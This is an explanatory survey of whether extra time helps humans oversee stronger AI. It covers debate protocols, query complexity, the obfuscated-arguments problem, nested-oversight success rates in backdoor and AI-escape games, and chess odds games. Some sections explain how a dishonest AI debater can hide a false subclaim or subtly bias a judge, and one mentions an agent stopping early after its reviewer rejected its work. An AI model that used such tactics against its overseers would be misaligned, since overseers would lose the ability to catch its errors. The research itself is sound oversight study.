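# Deliberation time and human oversight of stronger AI systems

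## Oversight, time budgets and how to tell who gains from extra time

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, decides whether the system's output is acceptable, such as whether to merge its code, act on its medical advice, or reward its answer during training. As long as the system is weaker than the overseer at the task, checking its work mostly takes attention. Once the system is stronger, the overseer has to judge work they could not have produced, and an obvious remedy is to spend more time on it. People usually think better with more time, at least up to a point, but AI systems often do too. It therefore matters which of them gains more, and whether the overseer gains enough to catch what is wrong with the output.

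### Why people judge work they could not have produced

This has already happened on a large scale in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

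An overseer can be short of time or short of knowledge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, describes supervision as hard to scale both when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Expert lawyers know how to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but it would take them a very long time. A person rating a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, may not know enough to judge it, and extra time may not help.

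Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both the general problem and the methods that address it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Human time is the limited resource in the 2016 description, but the problem described in 2022 would remain even if overseers had unlimited time.

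Shah and colleagues aim for human feedback as good as it would be if the overseer understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Extra time allows more reflection, but it helps the overseer understand the system's reasons only if the overseer can work them out or get somebody to explain them truthfully.

### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Most proposals for scalable oversight have AI systems do some of the explaining. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because only one agent can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues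 treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has no opponent and may be arguing for the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison, to see what an opponent adds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simpler baseline, direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without hearing from the stronger AI.

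These methods are hard to test when nobody can check the AI's work well enough to tell whether the method succeeded. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching, which uses a task on which the AI is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the AI, and the specialists take part only at the end, when they assess the result. In Cotra's running example, people with no medical training try, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook, to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) expresses the outcome as a gap, which a good oversight method narrows, between how well the AI serves its user's intent under non-expert supervision and how well it does so under expert supervision.

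Experimenters have to find or create the less capable group. A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that one easy way is to take people who could do the task and give them too little time. Bowman and colleagues did this in part of their 2022 experiment, setting a five-minute limit on questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. These participants lack only time, so giving them more is almost bound to help, but that result would generalize poorly to an overseer who lacks knowledge.

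Hiding information from the judge creates a milder version of the same problem. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw none of the story except short quotations the debaters chose to reveal, up to about 1.8% of the text per round on average. At that rate, about 56 rounds would reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as the debaters. When a system's advantage is better judgment rather than better access to a document, extra rounds are not guaranteed to close the gap.

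### Kinds of extra time

A time budget is the amount of time a person or an AI system may spend on one task or judgment. The simplest way to increase the overseer's budget is to allow more time for each judgment. For example, an overseer might get twenty minutes instead of five to review a proposed code change, with the same material on the screen.

More rounds of exchange differ from more thinking time because each round brings in new information. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska agent then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which favours Alaska until the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's verdict can flip at every step, and thinking harder between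 steps would not have helped a judge who had never heard of the expedited service. In their protocol, the exchange ends when an agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

Real judges run out of patience sooner. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and charged a small penalty for going on. With $p$ as the probability that the judge finally places on the correct answer and $t$ as the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score is

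$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

Another round is worthwhile if it multiplies $p$ by at least $2^{0.05}$, or about 1.035. A judge with 80% on the right answer would need to reach roughly 83%. Accuracy in such an experiment therefore partly reflects the judge's decision about how much time the question deserved.

Study, before or after the event, is the slowest kind of deliberation. An overseer can spend days learning a field before judging anything in it. For study afterwards, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a substantial piece of AI research and development and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If they cannot, work on that piece stops until they can. Study may supply knowledge that a longer look at one output would not, and the overseer can use that knowledge in later judgments.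 But study comes too late to prevent harm if the output is already in use.

### Hours, money and computation

"Twice as much time" is ambiguous because review time can be measured in elapsed hours, hours of labour or money. Suppose five reviewers read the same plan at the same time for two hours each, at a hypothetical $100 an hour. The decision is delayed by two hours, and the organisation uses ten hours of labour and pays $1,000. One reviewer working for ten hours might go deeper for the same cost, but would delay the decision five times as long. Labour or money is the natural unit for a decision that can wait, but elapsed time matters more if an agent is already acting in the world.

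These units fit AI systems badly. A company can run a hundred copies of an agent for an hour, or run one agent on faster hardware, so an hour doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of AI work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave each agent separate budgets for its own tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which users pay for), outside computing power for experiments, and time. Both runs used less than half of their token budgets. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. Doubling a limit therefore doesn't necessarily double the effort, and a comparison at "equal time" may compare a person who used every hour with an agent that stopped early.

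### Doing and judging, one clock or two

Checking a piece of work can be far easier than producing it. Irving and colleagues mention a robot doing a backflip, where anyone can see whether the robot landed even though hardly anyone could steer it through the move. AI help can make checking easier still, as with the long contract. Shah and colleagues argue that if a second AI system points to a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw without reading thousands of pages. On tasks like these, an overseer might be reliable even with a time budget much too small for doing the work.

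However, Shah and colleagues also consider a system whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though the system "knows" they are wrong. A person who worked through such a problem from the beginning might do better than one who started from the polished wrong answer. So an experiment in which people and AI systems perform the same task measures something related to oversight, but it could overestimate or underestimate how long a reviewer needs.

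Extending a review deadline may give more time to the overseer alone or to the AI system as well. If the system hands in a finished report and the overseer studies it for three days, only the overseer gains time. If the overseer spends those three days questioning the system, or if the system can keep revising the report, both gain time. Slower chess games also give both players more time. Much of the evidence on time comes from settings where both sides get more of it, so it is a poor guide to what happens when only the overseer does.

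### Returns to time and the crossing point

Returns to time are how much performance rises as the time budget grows. Researchers often state them per doubling of the budget, since going from one hour to two tends to matter more than going from 20 hours to 21. If the human starts behind the AI but has higher returns, human performance may catch up at some budget, called the crossing point.

How an AI system compares with a human depends heavily on how much each gains from extra time. In an invented example, the AI scores 40 on a task after two hours and the human scores 10. Each doubling of the time adds 5 points to the AI's score and 15 to the human's.

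| Hours for each (invented) | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 |
| 8 | 50 | 40 |
| 16 | 55 | 55 |
| 32 | 60 | 70 |

The human and the AI reach the same score at 16 hours. If only the human gets more time, the AI's score stays at 40 and the human matches it at 8 hours. If the gains are reversed, so that the AI adds 15 points per doubling of time and the human adds 5, the AI leads by 30 points at two hours, 40 at four and 50 at eight, and the human never catches up. With these reversed gains, if the AI's score stayed at its two-hour level, the human would catch up, but only after 128 hours.

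In general, if the AI leads by $G$ points at a starting budget $T_0$, and a doubling adds $h$ points for the human and $a$ for the AI, with $h$ greater than $a$, the crossing point is

$$T = T_0 \cdot 2^{\,G/(h-a)}.$$

The crossing point grows exponentially with the AI system's lead, so a human can need much more time to catch up with a somewhat better system. With the original gains, the crossing point would move from 16 hours to 32 if the AI scored 50 instead of 40 after two hours, and to 64 if it scored 60.

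In practice, the gain from each doubling of time varies. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, includes two tasks, one on concrete and one on page layout, where the gains shrink as a run goes on. The second quarter of the allotted time adds roughly 9 points to the agents' score, and the last quarter adds 2. The second quarter doubles the time spent, but the last quarter is only about 0.4 of a doubling. At a steady 9 points per doubling, the last quarter would add nearly 4 points, about twice what the agents gained. On an aircraft design task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one, so their returns on the extra time were negative.

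On some other tasks, AI performance improves sharply with extra time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has agents write tasks for training other AI models, and the model kimi-k3 raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time budget increased from 45 to 180 minutes. The longer budget let it try drafts on the target model, see how often that model passed, and adjust the difficulty. Extra time helps an agent that can test and correct its work. An agent without such feedback would probably gain less, as would a human overseer with nothing to test a judgment against.

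RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks attempted by both human experts and AI agents, is the best-known measured case in which the two groups' performance curves cross. When performance is plotted against dollars instead of hours, the crossing point is called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which human work achieves as much as an AI agent's on the same problem.

### Elo ratings

Games have no score out of 100 that would allow a curve like the one above, only wins, draws and losses. Chess players therefore use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

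$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions inherited from chess, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, where they apply the same formula to contests between AI systems. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, likewise call the scale an arbitrary one.

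The Elo formula for expected score uses only the difference between the players' ratings. If a slower game makes both players 100 points stronger, the expected score doesn't change, even though both are playing better chess. Comparing how many Elo points each player gains from extra time can therefore show whether it favours the human or the machine, but not whether the human now plays well enough to recognise a bad move.

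## What theory says about how much human time oversight needs

The most optimistic estimates of how far a little human time can go come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues applied it to debate in 2018. They modeled the human judge, who has limited time, as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

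Working alone, this judge can answer only questions in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one AI system supplies answers along with evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Adding an opponent who attacks the evidence lets the judge settle more problems still, and so does each further round. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

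Another of their examples, counting primes, shows how debate saves the judge time. There are 82,025 primes below $2^{20}$ (about a million). Suppose one AI debater, Alice, claims there are 82,026. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. The opposing debater, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. At a hypothetical ten seconds per number, a person would need about 2,900 hours to test the whole range. At the same pace, the judge could check the 20 additions and test the last number in three and a half minutes. Doubling the range would add one more addition.

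All of this assumes perfect play. A proof that an honest player can always win doesn't show that training will produce such a player. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should put learning at its centre, while calling it "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Polynomial time is also a loose limit for a person. A judge who compared every pair of sentences in a 1,000-sentence report would work in polynomial time but make about 500,000 comparisons.

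### Counting the judge's queries

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort more directly. They represent a yes-or-no question about an $n$-bit input as a function $f$ that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The debate query complexity of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, or query, to decide every case correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. The judge may read bits of the input or the debate transcript, choosing each based on the bits already read, and the transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

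Their main technique is cross-examination, which applies to any question that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, either because its output does not follow from its two inputs or because it is the final gate and Alice has written 1 there.
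3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate breaks its rule, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

When the correct answer is 0, Alice can write the true value at every gate, and Bob has no error to name. When the correct answer is 1, Alice must either write 1 at the final gate or write a false value somewhere. Because the circuit starts from the true input, the earliest gate with a false value has correct inputs, so it breaks its rule and Bob can name it.

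In a circuit with $s$ gates, it takes $\log_2 s$ bits to name one, and the three values take three more:

$$DQC(f) \leq \log_2 s + 3.$$

For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and 3 to check it. Alice has to write down more than a million values, and Bob may have to check them all. Doubling the size of the circuit doubles the debaters' work but adds one bit to what the judge reads, so the AIs spend nearly all the extra time that a harder question requires.

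Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same technique to the judge. If a polynomial-time judge could decide a debate by reading all of it, Alice can write out every step of the judge's computation and let Bob dispute one. The judge checks only that step. So $O(\log n)$ queries, meaning at most a constant multiple of $\log n$, are enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide. The problems that need only $O(\log n)$ queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the algorithm gets extra help that depends only on the length of the input.

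No judge can do much better than this. A judge who makes $\ell$ queries, choosing each based on earlier answers, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different positions. If each of the input's $n$ bits might matter, the judge therefore needs at least $\log_2 n$ queries, which is 20 for a million bits. Choosing queries at random saves no more than about three. If the judge's procedure takes a circuit of $n^3$ gates, the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 63 queries for the same input, which is still very few. They conclude that around 20 suffice whatever the complexity of the problem, but that ignores the constant.

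### From queries to minutes

Reading 23 bits takes seconds. Software could look up the disputed gate, leaving the person one check to make, so the time oversight takes depends almost entirely on how hard that check is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an easy check. One AI system submits a large code change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to whether the documentation matches the version in use. A human judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

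Other disputes might also end in a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract clause is fair to the client. A lawyer might need a day to answer it, and two lawyers might disagree. A count of queries leaves out this time and the time it takes to learn what the question means. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow.

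People also make mistakes when they check things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who checks parts of one AI system's claim without help from an opposing debater. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

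$$1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once it has passed enough checks. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by accident. In one illustration, $q$ is 0.2, and $c$ starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check. Two checks bring the risk of accepting a false claim below a target of 10%. With twelve or more checks, the model no longer guarantees that the person rejects a true claim less than 20% of the time.

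This model treats extra time as extra effort that the person divides among the checks. In another illustration, as the budget grew from 20 units to 180, the longest review that met both targets went from four checks to ten, while the shortest stayed at two. How the person spends the effort can matter as much as the amount. With 120 units, someone who verifies a matrix product by doing the whole multiplication might accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time. Five quick randomised tests at 24 units each lower the risk to 3.3%. But Zhang and colleagues chose these numbers and did not measure them in people. If they halve the mental load they assumed for the full multiplication, its risk falls to 3.4% and both methods meet the 5% target.

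Without an opponent, finding a single hidden flaw takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who tests a conference schedule by drawing its requirements at random, with replacement. If one of 100 requirements fails, the organiser needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it, so checking all 100 would be quicker. In cross-examination, Bob points to the flaw, so the judge doesn't have to search for it.

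### Flaws that neither side can locate

Bob can do this because the theorems about query complexity assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that by splitting an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

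Their example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so both know that one of the claims about the intervals is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and much of today's encryption relies on that being difficult. He can only guess, and the interval he picks almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge correctly approves Alice's claim about it, and Alice wins. A judge with ten times as long would reach the same verdict.

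One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Under the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But this takes a lot of writing. For the code change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

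Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, but only if Alice named the direction of the error correctly.

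Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to limit a dishonest Alice in this way, on average over many questions, with computing power not too far above Alice's. The computing power he needs grows steeply with the number of subclaims, $q$, because it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that branch only a little at each step.

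An honest Alice can also lose. Bob can assign low probabilities to many true subclaims, which makes an argument that needs all of them look weak. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

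### Sensitive arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how much stability helps. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

For example, suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper drawn at random from Alice's two thirds then has at least a one in four chance of exposing the error. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50.

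The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ such that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest possible value of $\sum_i t_i$. If the conclusion has been overturned and Bob draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that it is false is at least $1/\rho$. In the example with two thirds of the papers, $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true, $\rho$ equals $q$. The claim that a program contains no backdoor is of this kind, so random checks do little to shorten the search for one.

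Over $d$ levels of argument, the chance of catching a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 subclaims per level and five levels, there are about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom. If $\rho$ is 4, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, and about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance. If each run ends in a human judgment that takes a hypothetical five minutes, the total is about 255 hours. This is far less time than checking every subclaim would take, but far more than 23 bits would take, because Bob no longer knows where the flaw is.

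Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot exploit how people reach them. Such a protocol needs at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ queries to human judgment to keep its error rate at or below $\varepsilon$, or 820 in this example for an error rate of 10%. The total includes questions Bob asks while preparing a case. If an AI system could reliably predict the answers, it could presumably answer many of the queries itself, and the human judge would need less time.

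Protocols with one AI instead of two debaters still need stable arguments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They designed protocols with a single AI system for computations whose result stays the same when any small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers changes. The protocol that needs the fewest human answers uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, or a few dozen if errors in 5% of them would not change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made this robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but then each query takes several people's time.

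### When honest play is not enough

Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob has a good reply to any given strategy of Alice's. But even an honest debater with the right answer can choose what to emphasise. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would then reach the correct verdict but also form a belief about the cause that nobody had tested.

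Holland and colleagues analysed a protocol in which Alice reports a probability at every step and Bob can challenge any report that looks wrong. Alice can shift each report by an amount $\Delta$ too small for Bob to challenge, with almost no effect on who wins. Over $T$ steps, the information in these shifts grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until it reaches a ceiling, so a longer debate gives Alice more room to influence the judge on other matters. Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting Bob challenge the average shift over the last $W$ steps. With a window four times as long, Bob can detect a bias half as large, but the judge has to check more steps to settle the challenge.

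### Success rates at a 400-point gap

None of these theorems gives a success rate for overseeing existing AI systems. Engels and colleagues estimated this rate from contests between language models in four games. In each game, one side plays the overseer and the other tries to defeat it, and every model receives a separate Elo rating for each role. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between chatbot answers.

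| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden killer in a group | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
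| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improved, the escaping AI did not | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in general ability. The success rates come from a model of nested oversight, in which a trusted AI system vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result, so the figures are optimistic for a gap of that size. The debate result looks much better than the rest partly because a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, though the working ones were no harder to spot.

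Engels and colleagues used language models for both sides of every game and did not vary the time either side had, so any conversion from extra time to a success rate is an extrapolation. Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of winning a single contest. By the Elo formula, the overseer would have to gain about 380 points to raise that chance to 50%. If each doubling of the overseer's time added 50 points, an invented figure, the overseer would need about 200 times as much time. At 100 points per doubling, the overseer would need about 14 times as much. If the AI system had the same extra time and gained 30 points per doubling while the overseer gained 50, the overseer would need more than 500,000 times as much. These figures all assume that the gains never level off, but Engels and colleagues' model of skill has a plateau at each end.

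## Chess and other games played at different speeds

Chess results provide empirical estimates of how many Elo points a doubling of time is worth. People play chess at speeds from a minute a game to several days a move, and computer programs have been stronger than the best humans for about two decades. Players write a time limit as the minutes each side starts with plus the seconds it gains with every move. Over 60 moves, each second per move adds a minute, so a 3+2 game gives a player about five minutes in total and a 90+30 game about two hours. Games with a minute or two per player are called bullet, those with roughly three to eight minutes are blitz, longer ones are rapid, and those with an hour or more are classical.

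Slower games generally give both sides more time. The main exception is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. Special versions of it play people online "at odds", which means that Leela starts with a piece missing. They search a limited number of positions per move and reply within a second or two, whatever the time limit. The time limit therefore affects almost only the human, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on the chess site Lichess, points out.

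### Leela without a knight or a queen

In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated how strong the program was when it started without a knight.

| Speed | Games | Lichess rating | FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid (5+5 or slower) | about 200 | about 2800 | about 2630 |
| Blitz (3+2 to 5+3) | about 140 | about 3000 | about 2700 |
| Bullet (1+1) | about 180 | above 3400 | off the human scale |

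The bullet figure is very uncertain. Leela won 178 games and drew two against opponents with an average rating of 2560. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a rating of about 3460, but one more draw instead of a win would have lowered it by 70 points. The rows are also hard to compare. Between blitz and rapid, Leela's rating falls by 200 points on the Lichess scale but only 70 on the FIDE scale. Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed, so part of any difference between speeds may come from the rating scales and not from the time limit.

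In April 2025, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, made estimates of the FIDE rating a person would need to score 50% against Leela when it plays White without a queen.

| Time limit | Human's total over 60 moves | FIDE rating needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1+0 | 1 minute | 2850 |
| 2+0 or 1+1 | 2 minutes | 2550 |
| 3+0 or 2+1 | 3 minutes | 2450 |
| 3+1 | 4 minutes | 2400 |
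| 5+0 or 3+2 | 5 minutes | 2350 |
| 10+0 | 10 minutes | 2200 |
| 10+5 | 15 minutes | 2150 |

Going from one minute to two is worth about 300 rating points to the human. Going from two minutes to four is worth 150, as is going from five to ten, although Kaufman had few games at the two slowest speeds. Other conditions can matter as much as doubling the time. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of queen-odds games at 3+2. A person needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White but only 2607 when it had Black, because the developers had trained the network only for White.

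A prize challenge in March 2026 offered a more direct comparison. Kaufman promised $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games, most of them at about three minutes, so he added a second per move. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so the extra second gave them about 40% more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela performed over 100 rating points better at the faster speeds. But players had usually practised at those speeds before playing the slower games, so some of the difference probably reflects experience. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, with 20 points to Leela's 14.

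With enough time, a much weaker player can do better against a chess program than one of the world's best players in a hurry. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2473, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. Benjamin had 60 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela would move almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won two games, lost one and drew five. The day after the match, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, lost to Leela by 8.5 to 0.5 with the same advantage, but with only three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Both results appear in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The comparison isn't perfect, because Leela's search limit rose from 20,000 positions a move to 30,000 after the first day, and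 both of Benjamin's wins came before that. But The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a similar result from that May, when Hikaru Nakamura, by then second in the world, lost 14–2 in blitz despite an extra knight.

Improvements to the program can quickly cancel what a person gains from extra time. In March 2024, David Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 against the first version of Leela that played without a knight. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, scored 2 out of 10 at the same speed against a version with a network trained for odds games. By the Elo formula, the two results differ by about 430 points, though they come from only 16 games. If each doubling of thinking time is worth 150 points, a person would need about seven times as long to make up the difference.

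### Online volunteers and a tournament in Jerusalem

Most people who play Leela online choose the handicap and the speed themselves. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who win regularly lose interest or move to harder odds, while those who keep losing carry on. That makes Leela look stronger than it is. People may also give up lost positions sooner than usual, because the games don't count towards their ratings.

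Another explanation in the same analysis is that people copy Leela's fast pace and so use less time than the clock allows. Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster who was once fifth in the world, lost three of four 3+0 games to Leela, which played without its queen, and thought the main reason was that he moved faster than he needed to. An overseer questioning a fast AI system might hurry in the same way. If so, a longer deadline would help less than expected from the chess ratings.

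Slow odds games are rare. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that bullet and blitz results prove little because people overlook obvious things at those speeds. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players seldom agree to long games for modest prizes. It is also harder to tell in slow games whether someone is secretly using another chess program.

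A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 avoided both problems. Nineteen players faced Leela at a chess club for prize money, playing at 90+30 while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. In 3+2 games with the same handicap against grandmasters in the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909.

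Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* rounds the difference to 600 points and concludes that a missing piece widens the gap, because people are usually estimated to play only about 500 points better in classical chess than in blitz. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Leela's performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, which gives a gap of only about 490 points. Many of the other players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If these players were, Leela performed better than 2321 and the true gap is smaller than 600.

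Either way, people gained a lot from extra time. Going from five minutes to two hours is about 4.6 doublings, so a gap of 490 to 590 rating points implies a gain of roughly 105 to 130 points per doubling. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, an even match against Leela would need a player rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

### Why time helps the player who is ahead

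A player with an extra rook can win just by avoiding serious mistakes, and extra time helps them check each move. For this reason, the Leela Chess Zero developers expected humans to do better at slower speeds. They suggested that for anyone who can beat Leela at odds in a slow game, there must be some faster speed at which the match is fair.

Small improvements in care add up over a long game. Suppose a player has a 2% chance of making a losing mistake on each move. The chance of getting through 60 moves without one is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. If extra time halves the risk per move to 1%, the chance rises to 55%, and at 0.5% it is 74%.

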